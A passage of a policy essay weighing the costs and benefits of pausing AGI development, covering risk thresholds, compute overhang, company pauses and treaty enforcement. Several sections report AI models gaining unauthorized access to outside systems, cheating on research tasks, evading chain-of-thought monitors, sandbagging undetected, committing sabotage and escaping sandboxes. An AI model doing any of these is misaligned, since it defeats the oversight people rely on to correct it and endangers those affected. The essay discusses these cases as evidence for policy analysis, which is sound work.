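| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.74 points |
| 10% | 0.08 points | 0.60 points |
| 1% | 0.008 points | 0.20 points |

Someone who counts deaths should therefore think delay does much less harm if they doubt that AGI would defeat aging. For someone who counts every year in full, the doubt matters little unless they are nearly certain that AGI wouldn't defeat aging, because even a 10% chance of 1,400 years is worth more to them than the 40 years people already have.

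## How much risk would a year of delay remove?

A year of delay is worthwhile only if it makes AGI safer by at least the threshold amount, and we can't tell from the thresholds whether it would. If AGI were just as dangerous after the year, about 0.76% of people would have died in the meantime and everyone else would then face the same risk.

In an online debate with Barnett, one participant objected that postponing extinction by five years would at least give everyone five more years of life. Barnett agreed that this would be a good reason to delay an asteroid, but an asteroid has no benefits, and he expects AI to save lives. His reply works only if launching AGI is worth the risk. If it isn't, people are better off delaying it forever, even if safety research achieves nothing. Another participant guessed that, by ordinary moral standards, launching stops being worth the risk when it would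 kill somewhere between 5% and 20% of people in expectation.

### Guesses about a five-year delay

Barnett doubts that even a long, well-timed delay would lower existential risk by more than a tiny amount, though he admitted that he had said little to justify this. He wouldn't accept a five-year delay that lowered the risk by 0.001 percentage points. If it lowered the risk by something like ten points, he would seriously consider supporting a pause and might campaign for one.

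One of his opponents thought a five-year delay would reduce the risk by about ten percentage points, and another thought it would reduce it by at least that and probably a lot more. A third thought a well-timed pause of five years or less could halve the risk, because it would greatly increase the total safety work. They offered little more evidence than he did.

Part of this disagreement is about how dangerous AGI is, since a delay can't remove more risk than AGI poses. On the crude count, a five-year delay has to remove about 3.8 percentage points of extinction risk to be worthwhile.

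| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk needed to justify the first year's delay | Points removed if five years halve the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 38% | 1 |
| 10% | 7.6% | 5 |
| 20% | 3.8% | 10 |
| 50% | 1.5% | 25 |

At Barnett's starting figure of 2%, halving the risk in five years wouldn't justify the delay, but at 10% it would.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) gives one of the few explicit estimates. He puts the risk of launching superintelligence immediately at 50% and guesses that each year of alignment research would remove about one percentage point. That is only 2% of the risk in the first year, but it would narrowly justify a delay on the crude count. He calls both numbers very uncertain. He needed them only to the nearest factor of ten, which is too imprecise to choose between one point and 0.76.

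### Using the time, and wasting it

Researchers could use a delay to study why training produces unintended goals and to design better tests. Developers could secure their systems against theft and escape, and governments could hire inspectors and write rules. Some of this work takes time no matter how much money people spend on it.

Anthropic's inquiry into its own security incidents is a small example. On July 30, 2026, the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet and they kept referring to their surroundings as a simulation. Six weeks later it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). By then its staff had found a fourth incident, searched about 481 million transcripts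 for others, and rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence to see whether the models acted differently. They concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and that the company shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

The assessment also shows how time can improve testing. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of such severe misbehavior. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. It has since added such an exercise. But it expects that other gaps remain, and a year of delay would close only the gaps that someone thought to look for.

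A delay could also achieve little if most safety researchers can't access the most advanced systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plan in August to release an internal model that seemed more powerful than its best public one. Holding the model back protects the public from misuse, but it also prevents outside researchers from studying it. If a pause on deployment kept every advanced system inside its developer, most of the world's safety researchers would spend the year working on older systems.

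People might also put less effort into safety during a pause. A company that can't sell a better model has less reason to pay for research that would make it safe, and a government that has just passed a ban may turn to other problems. Regulation can also target the wrong thing. For example, a rule that applied only above a certain amount of training computation would miss a system that became dangerous through better methods. These failures are avoidable, but forbidding training alone would not prevent them. A pause would be more likely to make AGI safer if it also required access for outside researchers and funded their work.

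### Early time and late time

If governments can arrange only one year of delay, they could use it now or when developers are about to build AGI. About the same number of people would die because of the delay either way.

McAleese gives a reason to expect a year of delay to remove more risk if it comes later. As AGI gets closer, safety researchers can be more confident that they are studying the methods the first superintelligence will use. Bostrom's proposal for a late pause depends on the same idea.

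A change in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how early work can lose its value. Companies often watch for misbehavior by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Fortune reported in September that Astra does part of its reasoning in a form other than ordinary language, which is harder for people to follow. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said that the first press report had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited its use of the new design. Even so, researchers who had spent a pause in 2024 perfecting ways to read written reasoning would have been working on something that developers could later partly abandon.

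The drawback of a late pause is that stopping is hardest then, because companies are close to a very valuable product and fear that a rival will finish first. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public on November 19, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest initial public offering ever. Its shareholders have a lot to lose from a halt just before AGI. The systems are also most dangerous at that point, even if they never leave the laboratory.

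Developers also may not recognize when to pause, because pausing at a certain level of capability requires tests that still work at that level. Models now score too high on Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether they can automate AI research for the tests to tell them apart. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal site ai.rud.is, describes the company as noticeably less sure of its "low" rating for that risk as a result.

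A made-up example shows how much the difficulty of stopping matters. Suppose a year-long early pause would remove 5% of the risk and a late one 25%. The late pause is then the better goal unless it is less than a fifth as likely to happen. Someone who thinks competition will make a late pause nearly impossible should prefer an early one, even if they accept that research would be much less productive during it.

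Governments can do much of the preparation for a late pause while development continues, including training inspectors, agreeing on tests and giving outside evaluators legal access. If they start only when AGI is ready, the most productive months for research may pass before the inspectors arrive.

### Evidence on the pace of safety research

Nobody has measured how much a year of delay would reduce extinction risk. Researchers have measured how quickly they can fix known faults in existing models, and developers have published ratings of how dangerous those models are. Neither the measurements nor the ratings can be converted into percentage points of extinction risk.

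The most encouraging result appeared in August 2026 in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in a fellowship program at Anthropic, set AI agents to work on ten faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. A team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault. For up to 48 hours, the agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on small open models for about 30 minutes at a time, and shared their results. They aimed to improve scores on three to five safety tests without badly damaging the model's general abilities.

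For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while the best human proposal closed 20%. The human proposals came from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

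Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was lopsided. The humans submitted an idea and couldn't revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. The fixes may also have impaired instruction-following. Scores on a test of this ability fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, but the test was too small to show whether those losses were real.

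A smaller experiment was closer to the work a developer would need done. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the early version's score on a broad audit of behavior to 65%. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

These results suggest that a year could soon contain far more safety research than it does now. They also strengthen the case for late time, because only capable models can do this work. But the agents succeeded on faults that people already knew how to measure. Yudkowsky and Soares fear failures for which nobody has a test, and an agent that works by raising a score can't make progress without a test. Harder faults may also appear only during tasks that last for days, so each experiment would take much longer. Chen and colleagues warn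 that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Reviewers confirmed that the agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a lucky score, and none of the 39 produced a result that the study reports. More determined cheating would be a bigger problem. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic told investors, in an October 26 filing before its stock offering, that misaligned behavior by its own models could undermine the safety research those models carry out.

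Developers also report quick improvement from one model to the next. In a simulated version of Anthropic's worst incident, the model responsible, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI reports that in a test based on the attack on Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases, and Astra in none. Developers wrote both tests after the incidents, so the results show that companies can reduce a fault after it has caused an incident. Anthropic also found that the newer models took the harmful action only after stating that their environment was simulated, and it is cautious about predicting what they would do in a real one.

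OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. On more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. But it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that testers had mostly instructed the model to do this. The technology site The Stack reported that Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, was "deeply worried" by the trend and wrote that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now."

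That combination makes progress hard to judge. Fewer flags could mean that Astra misbehaves less or that the monitors miss more of its misbehavior. OpenAI's other tests support the first explanation, but developers can be less sure of it as monitoring gets worse. If a year of research improved behavior but weakened monitoring, the real risk might be higher than it appeared.

Anthropic's overall risk ratings rose slightly over the same period. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the company's deployed models posed a very low, though not fully negligible, risk of taking actions that lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic reached nearly the same verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By July it rated the risk for Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview," as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*. In August the company raised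 its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low," citing the security incidents.

The models became much more capable over those ten months, so each rating describes a different and more dangerous product, and the ratings don't show that safety research went backward. Someone deciding on a pause needs to know how fast the risk would fall if capability stopped advancing, and no developer has paused long enough to find out. The ratings do suggest that safety work hasn't clearly outpaced capability so far, which is some reason to want a pause. They also concern present models, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

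Outside reviewers have checked some of this reasoning. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that put the risk from automated research at very low, and concluded that the report didn't adequately support the claim. In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their work "relatively lightweight" and say that they relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz sums up the result as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. A more thorough check is under way. METR has agreed to investigate the security incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff.

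The evidence shows that safety researchers can fix some faults within days or months, which counts against Barnett's view that their time achieves almost nothing. He could still be right that those faults have little to do with extinction.

### Overhang

A pause might also be followed by a sudden jump in capability, because computing power or knowledge of better methods can build up during the pause and developers can then use it all at once. This buildup is called an overhang.

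Suppose that the largest training run triples in size every year because companies keep buying chips, and that AGI needs a run 81 times as large as today's. AGI would then arrive in four years. Now suppose governments ban larger runs for the first two years but let companies keep buying chips. When the ban ends, developers can immediately train a system with nine times today's computation, and they still reach AGI in year four. The pause's only effect is that safety researchers lose two years of intermediate systems they could have studied.

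If governments also freeze the number of chips, growth resumes where it stopped and AGI arrives in year six. A late ban on training alone would cause some delay but a bigger jump in the size of training runs. If it ran from year three to year five, developers could go straight from a run 27 times today's size to one 243 times today's size, well past the level needed for AGI.

Real jumps would probably be smaller. Developers learn from each generation how to build the next, and they would have to do some of that learning after the ban. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they expected a long halt. They would still need many to serve customers with existing models, though, and could later switch those chips to training. A short pause creates little overhang. In the example, a 90-day pause would let the next run be about a third larger than it would otherwise have been.

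Limits on chips don't stop people from inventing better algorithms, which can produce a jump in capability on the same hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research into algorithms partly for this reason. A gentler option is to raise the permitted size of training runs in steps after the pause, so researchers can study each new level before developers move to the next. This works only if the limits hold after the pause as well as during it.

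McAleese worries more about who could build AGI after a long delay. As hardware gets cheaper, more groups can afford it, and some will have no safety staff. If the cost of computation halved every two years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $310 million after a ten-year halt. He thinks more competitors would make the race worse and coordination harder. He also thinks large laboratories are at least visible to inspectors. He would prefer to slow hardware progress, which keeps the number of builders small without taking time away from safety research.

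### Nuclear war and pandemics during the wait

A delay would also prolong humanity's exposure to other dangers that a well-aligned superintelligence might end. Using estimates from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, McAleese puts the total existential risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes, natural pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at about 0.003% a year. He estimates that a year of alignment research would reduce existential risk by one percentage point, about 300 times as much. If the dangers on this list were the only ones besides AI, he writes, humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

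New technologies are a bigger worry. Ord put the existential risk this century from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and gave similar figures for unforeseen dangers. McAleese combines these into about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. Spread evenly over the century, that is nearly 0.09 percentage points a year. A year of delay would therefore lower total existential risk if it removed more than about 0.09 points of AI risk. If AI risk started at 10% and research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, each year of delay would lower total risk for about 23 years.

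That calculation may be too favorable to hurrying, because it assumes that a successful launch would end all the other risks at once. AGI that obeyed its users could still help some of them make weapons. But those other risks may grow instead of staying level, which would shorten the acceptable wait. Ord's figures are also one philosopher's judgments from 2020.

Newer estimates mostly concern disasters that people would survive. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert gave a 5% chance of nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people by 2045, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. The experts' figure is about 0.24% a year. If such a war killed a billion people, each year of waiting would add 2.4 million expected deaths to the 62 million from other causes. On the crude count, the cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay would rise only from 0.76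 to 0.79 percentage points. McAleese adds that countries at war would find it harder to cooperate on AI.

AI itself adds to the risk of pandemics. In a 2025 study by the same institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused pandemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, which a model had already done on one such test. The experts thought that screening orders for synthetic DNA and adding safeguards to AI models would lower the figure to about 0.4%. A pause now would leave existing models in use, but it could stop newer ones from raising the risk further. Governments could introduce the screening without AGI.

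Some people would rather build superintelligence before other dangerous technologies so that it can help with them. If it arrives last, humanity has to survive each of the others without its help and then face the risk from AI as well. McAleese objects that rushing leaves less time for alignment, which could cancel the benefit. He would instead slow both AI and the most dangerous other technologies, such as some kinds of synthetic biology, and speed up protective ones. If countries could agree to do that, they could wait longer for AGI without facing the other dangerous technologies first, but he acknowledges that this would be difficult to agree on.

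## Could a pause be enforced, and would it end?

A pause makes AGI safer only if developers stop, and AGI can provide a cure for aging only if they later resume. Bostrom describes three forms a pause could take: a leading company could pause until its rivals catch up, a government could impose a moratorium, or several governments could agree on a prohibition. A treaty might last for decades, much longer than a company could pause alone, but rival governments would have to sign it and monitor one another's compliance.

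### A company that spends its lead

If one developer is ahead when AGI becomes possible, it can spend some or all of its lead on extra safety work. Nobody else has to agree, though outsiders can't tell whether the company has paused unless it gives them access. The pause ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this form relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent. He thinks the competitor might agree to halt too if the danger is clear by the time it catches up.

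The length of a company's lead limits both the harm and the benefit of its pause. A company three months ahead can delay AGI by only about three months, so on the crude count its pause is worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by about 0.19 percentage points. But the company could misjudge its lead. Suppose, as a made-up example, that launching now carries a 10% risk, a pause would lower that to 8%, and a less careful rival would launch at 20%. Even ignoring deaths during the wait, the pause does more harm than good if the rival has more than a one-in-six chance of launching first.

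StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and that they are seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused part of their work this year. Some pauses affected pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Others affected reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

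| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July–August | Claude models' break-ins during tests | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, though the largest planned run waited until August 28 |
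| OpenAI, September | A model's limited access to the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, until October 1 |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, until January |

Anthropic described its summer pauses in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. None of the four pauses was a complete halt. OpenAI continued smaller training runs in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In notes described in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing during the present delay and will make up for some of the lost time.

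OpenAI says it used the August pause to isolate untrusted code, tighten network restrictions and monitor more of its models' activity. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of any sign of trouble. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the activity. The company had taken about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so meeting these targets would be a large improvement. In its August post, OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

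Even so, a model reached the internet in September through a configuration error. During the pause that followed, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its strengthened defenses. The agents found ways to escape their confined environments, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could easily have used undetected by its monitors. The company found all these flaws in 11 days, which supports the claim that developers can make good use of a short pause.

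Outsiders have confirmed little of this. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

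Anthropic says it is using its delay to improve alignment and prevent theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security and is moving more than 100 other employees. It has also fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. But he presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

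Competition seems to limit how long the companies will pause. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

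Companies can therefore interrupt valuable work soon after finding a problem and resume it within weeks. But each company set its own conditions for resuming, its competitors carried on, and none had to rely on a rival's promise. A global pause lasting years would be much harder on each of these points.

### A national moratorium

A government can legally require every company in its territory to pause, including those that would otherwise refuse. Its officials could demand computing records, inspect data centers and protect employees who report violations. The pause would last until the government ended it.

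Amodei thinks voluntary measures are insufficient because a single company that ignored them could endanger everyone. He wants regulators to have the power to block the training, release or internal use of dangerous models. He also wants external evaluators to work inside every frontier company, much as supervisors do in banks. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and models could exceed them only with matching improvements in safety. He proposes no figures for the thresholds.

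OpenAI suggests basing thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure of the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better. Regulators could measure perplexity cheaply, but reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity alone would miss that improvement.

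Bostrom thinks safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but he doubts officials could write them precisely enough. Companies might then spend their time on paperwork that does little to reduce the danger. A law modeled on the best current practice wouldn't satisfy every critic, since Mowshowitz calls even Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate."

A national moratorium has two other weaknesses. It might exempt national security work, which would move development into secret military programs with less public oversight and perhaps less competent alignment research. It also leaves foreign developers free to continue. If American companies stopped for five years and Chinese companies kept their present pace, the Chinese would catch up within about a year. The American ban would then delay AGI by about a year, however long it lasted. Supporters can reply that Chinese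 developers would probably slow down too, because they learn from American models and want American chips. But that would lengthen the delay only until China no longer needed American models or chips.

### What an international ban would have to check

Soares' institute, MIRI, has drafted a treaty that shows how much inspectors would have to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, but let people keep using existing AI. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a type of AI chip introduced in 2022, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit at typical efficiency, so inspectors could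 mostly ignore anything smaller.

The draft describes these numbers as best guesses that need further study. Governments might also leave them out of the treaty itself. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), for example, leaves the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed from the NPT.

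Inspectors would start with the most advanced chips, because very few companies can make them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print them, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of them. Inspectors could count new chips as they left the factory. Finding the millions that companies have already bought would be harder, and smugglers have moved restricted chips into China.

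Large data centers are easy to spot from their buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, but a secret project needn't be that large. In a year, about 8,000 H100s could complete a training run that uses a hundred times the proposed compute limit. They would draw around 11 megawatts, no more than many factories use. Satellite images would therefore be a poor substitute for knowing where the chips are.

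Inspectors would also have to check whether the chips were answering users' questions or training a new model, because thousands of data centers might keep running if existing chatbots stayed in use. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data quickly, so one method is to limit the connections between them. Another is to log the work and rerun random samples to see whether the results match. Both methods would require access to computers that hold commercial and military secrets, and nobody has tested either on a large scale against a government determined to cheat.

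A complete shutdown of the largest centers would be much easier to verify than a long pause that allowed ordinary use to continue, because an idle center uses little power and gives off little heat. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were nearly level in AI development as dangerous systems approached, they could agree to suspend large training runs for a short, fixed period and let inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centers were idle. Small secret sites could still escape notice.

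Better algorithms are the hardest part to control. Suppose new methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After five years, a training run at the treaty's limit would achieve as much as a run 243 times larger would today. That larger run would use about 12 times as much computation as GPT-4's training. The MIRI draft therefore bans some research as well as large training runs. But researchers can develop an idea on a few chips or on paper, so inspectors would have to rely on interviews, informants and intelligence agencies. Such surveillance is one reason Bostrom fears that enforcing a ban could make the world more totalitarian.

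### An arms treaty that held and one that didn't

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. For 13 years, inspectors from each country checked what left a missile plant in the other. The treaty survived the collapse of the Soviet Union but ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

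The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992.

A treaty could probably limit large training runs for a time, but it would have much more trouble stopping research. The AI chips used in those runs are more like missiles, which inspectors could count because they were large and came from a few known factories. Algorithms are more like germ weapons, which are hard to detect because the germs grow in equipment that also makes vaccines, and a laboratory can destroy its stocks before inspectors arrive.

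### What governments have agreed to so far

No major government has agreed to slow AI. President Trump opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) explains that he and his officials use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so his opposition covers much more than the systems MIRI wants to ban. Trump also called the technology "almost completely good" but said people had to watch it.

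On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Auditors could help enforce a later pause, but the accord's measures don't limit how fast companies develop AI.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two countries also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which would meet by November. Before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides wanted to use the dialogue to share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according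 to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

After the meeting on November 19, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement from the talks included this. According to China's state news agency, Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent also said the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

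A warning channel and shared tests would help prepare for a joint pause, but neither government has committed to pausing. American policy could change. Lotz writes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027.

### If less careful developers carry on

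Opponents of a pause fear that the most responsible developers would stop while others continued. Amodei writes that declining to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he wants any agreement with those powers to address secret cheating. Bostrom adds that a treaty without tight enforcement would leave development to the least cooperative states and to secret programs. Even a failed campaign for a pause could do harm by convincing governments that AI is a strategic prize.

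Pause advocates reply that inspectors don't need to catch every cheat immediately. Suppose a secret project needs four years to reach AGI and inspectors have a 50% chance of finding it each year. It would escape detection only about 6% of the time, compared with 50% for a project that needed one year. Inspections therefore work better when the permitted systems are far from AGI. That is a reason to pause early, although researchers might learn more from a late pause.

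Governments would also have to act on what inspectors found. Yudkowsky has said they should be willing to bomb a rogue data center as a last resort. Such a threat might deter cheating, but a mistaken accusation between nuclear powers could start a war.

A treaty could avoid the military exemption by banning all new frontier systems, whoever built them. Bostrom agrees that such a treaty, if effectively verified, might carry less risk of militarization than a national ban. The understanding reached in Shenzhen is much weaker, since a government could keep humans involved in military decisions and still build more powerful military AI.

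### If the pause never ends

Other critics fear that a temporary pause might become permanent. Everyone who could have been saved by medicine developed with AGI would then lose that chance, unless researchers found the same treatments without it. Bostrom gives two reasons why people might keep postponing a launch. One is that people give far more weight to immediate dangers than to distant ones. He compares them to a swimmer who resolves to go in but balks at the cold water each time. The other is that the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, because by the time they grew old, others with decades left to live would have replaced them.

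The second reason seems weak in the United States, where the average senator is in their mid-sixties and so has a lot to lose from delay. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries about it more if a single developer dominates or an international body has broad power over timing.

Even a small chance that a short pause becomes permanent can make it much harder to justify. Suppose a two-year pause has a 5% chance of becoming permanent, and that ordinary medicine would take 50 years to defeat aging. The expected delay is then about 4.4 years. On the crude count, the pause would have to lower extinction risk by about 3.3 percentage points instead of 1.5. A permanent ban would also avoid the risk of launching AGI. If that risk is 10%, the 5% chance of a ban offsets half a point of the required reduction.

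People who care about future generations have their own reason to fear a permanent ban, because it might keep humanity from achieving most of what it could. A century-long ban would worry them much less.

Scientists have ended at least one voluntary research pause successfully. In July 1974, leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. By 1982, American regulators had approved human insulin made by bacteria with an added human gene. The pause had a clear purpose, and the scientists who called for it wanted to resume their work. Many supporters of an AI ban have no such wish. Bostrom thinks a moratorium would be more likely to become permanent if it grew out of a political movement that made superintelligence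 taboo.

One safeguard against a permanent pause is an expiry date, which would end the pause unless governments renewed it. They could still make it permanent, as happened with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years and which its members extended indefinitely in 1995. The pause could also end while AGI was still dangerous if its treaty limited extensions, as New START did. That treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension and expired in February 2026.

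Advocates can instead set conditions for resuming. Amodei suggests checkpoints where a developer would have to provide evidence of specific safety properties before a more capable model could advance. Altman's proposed limits on superintelligence would loosen as confidence in safety grew and people became more capable. Both approaches allow development to continue in steps, but they offer little protection against a permanent ban if nobody can meet the standard or if officials keep raising it. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

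Governments could combine the two safeguards in a pause that lapsed after two years unless they found that developers had failed a published test. Each renewal would need a reason that outsiders could check. This would still depend on a reliable test, and a majority afraid of AI could vote to change the rules.

Fears of leakage and permanence seldom apply equally to the same pause. If developers can easily escape a halt, it probably won't last forever, because one of them will eventually build AGI. If inspectors can stop development everywhere, less careful developers are a smaller problem, but no competitor is left to end the halt by building AGI. A company that uses a three-month lead to pause runs little risk of a permanent ban, while the worldwide prohibition that Yudkowsky and Soares want would need the strongest rules for ending it.

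## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf?

Whether companies launch AGI or governments stop them, a few people will make a choice that could lead to many other people's deaths. Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves this out, because a heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation, and nobody else dies if it fails.

### Asking eight billion people

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge just as it starts to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers, whereas Sam Altman, Häggström writes, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI's models may put at risk.

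A jump across the canal that saves only five minutes is too easy to refuse. AGI might save billions of lives, so a closer case would be a driver whose dying passenger needs a hospital on the other side. Jumping might then give that passenger the best chance of surviving, but the driver would still have to ask the other passengers.

In its strongest form, the objection is that nobody may impose a serious risk of death on other people without their agreement, even when taking the risk is in their interest. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds. By the same principle, even if Bostrom's calculations were right about every person alive, a company would still need their agreement to launch AGI.

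The word "serious" matters, since every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking. Häggström accepts tiny risks too. He discusses the "Faust parameter," computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest probability of extinction at which a person would still let AI development continue. Aaronson's own is 2%. Häggström says only that his is well below the present risk, which he puts at 10% or more. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to accept it, so somebody has to decide whose limit applies.

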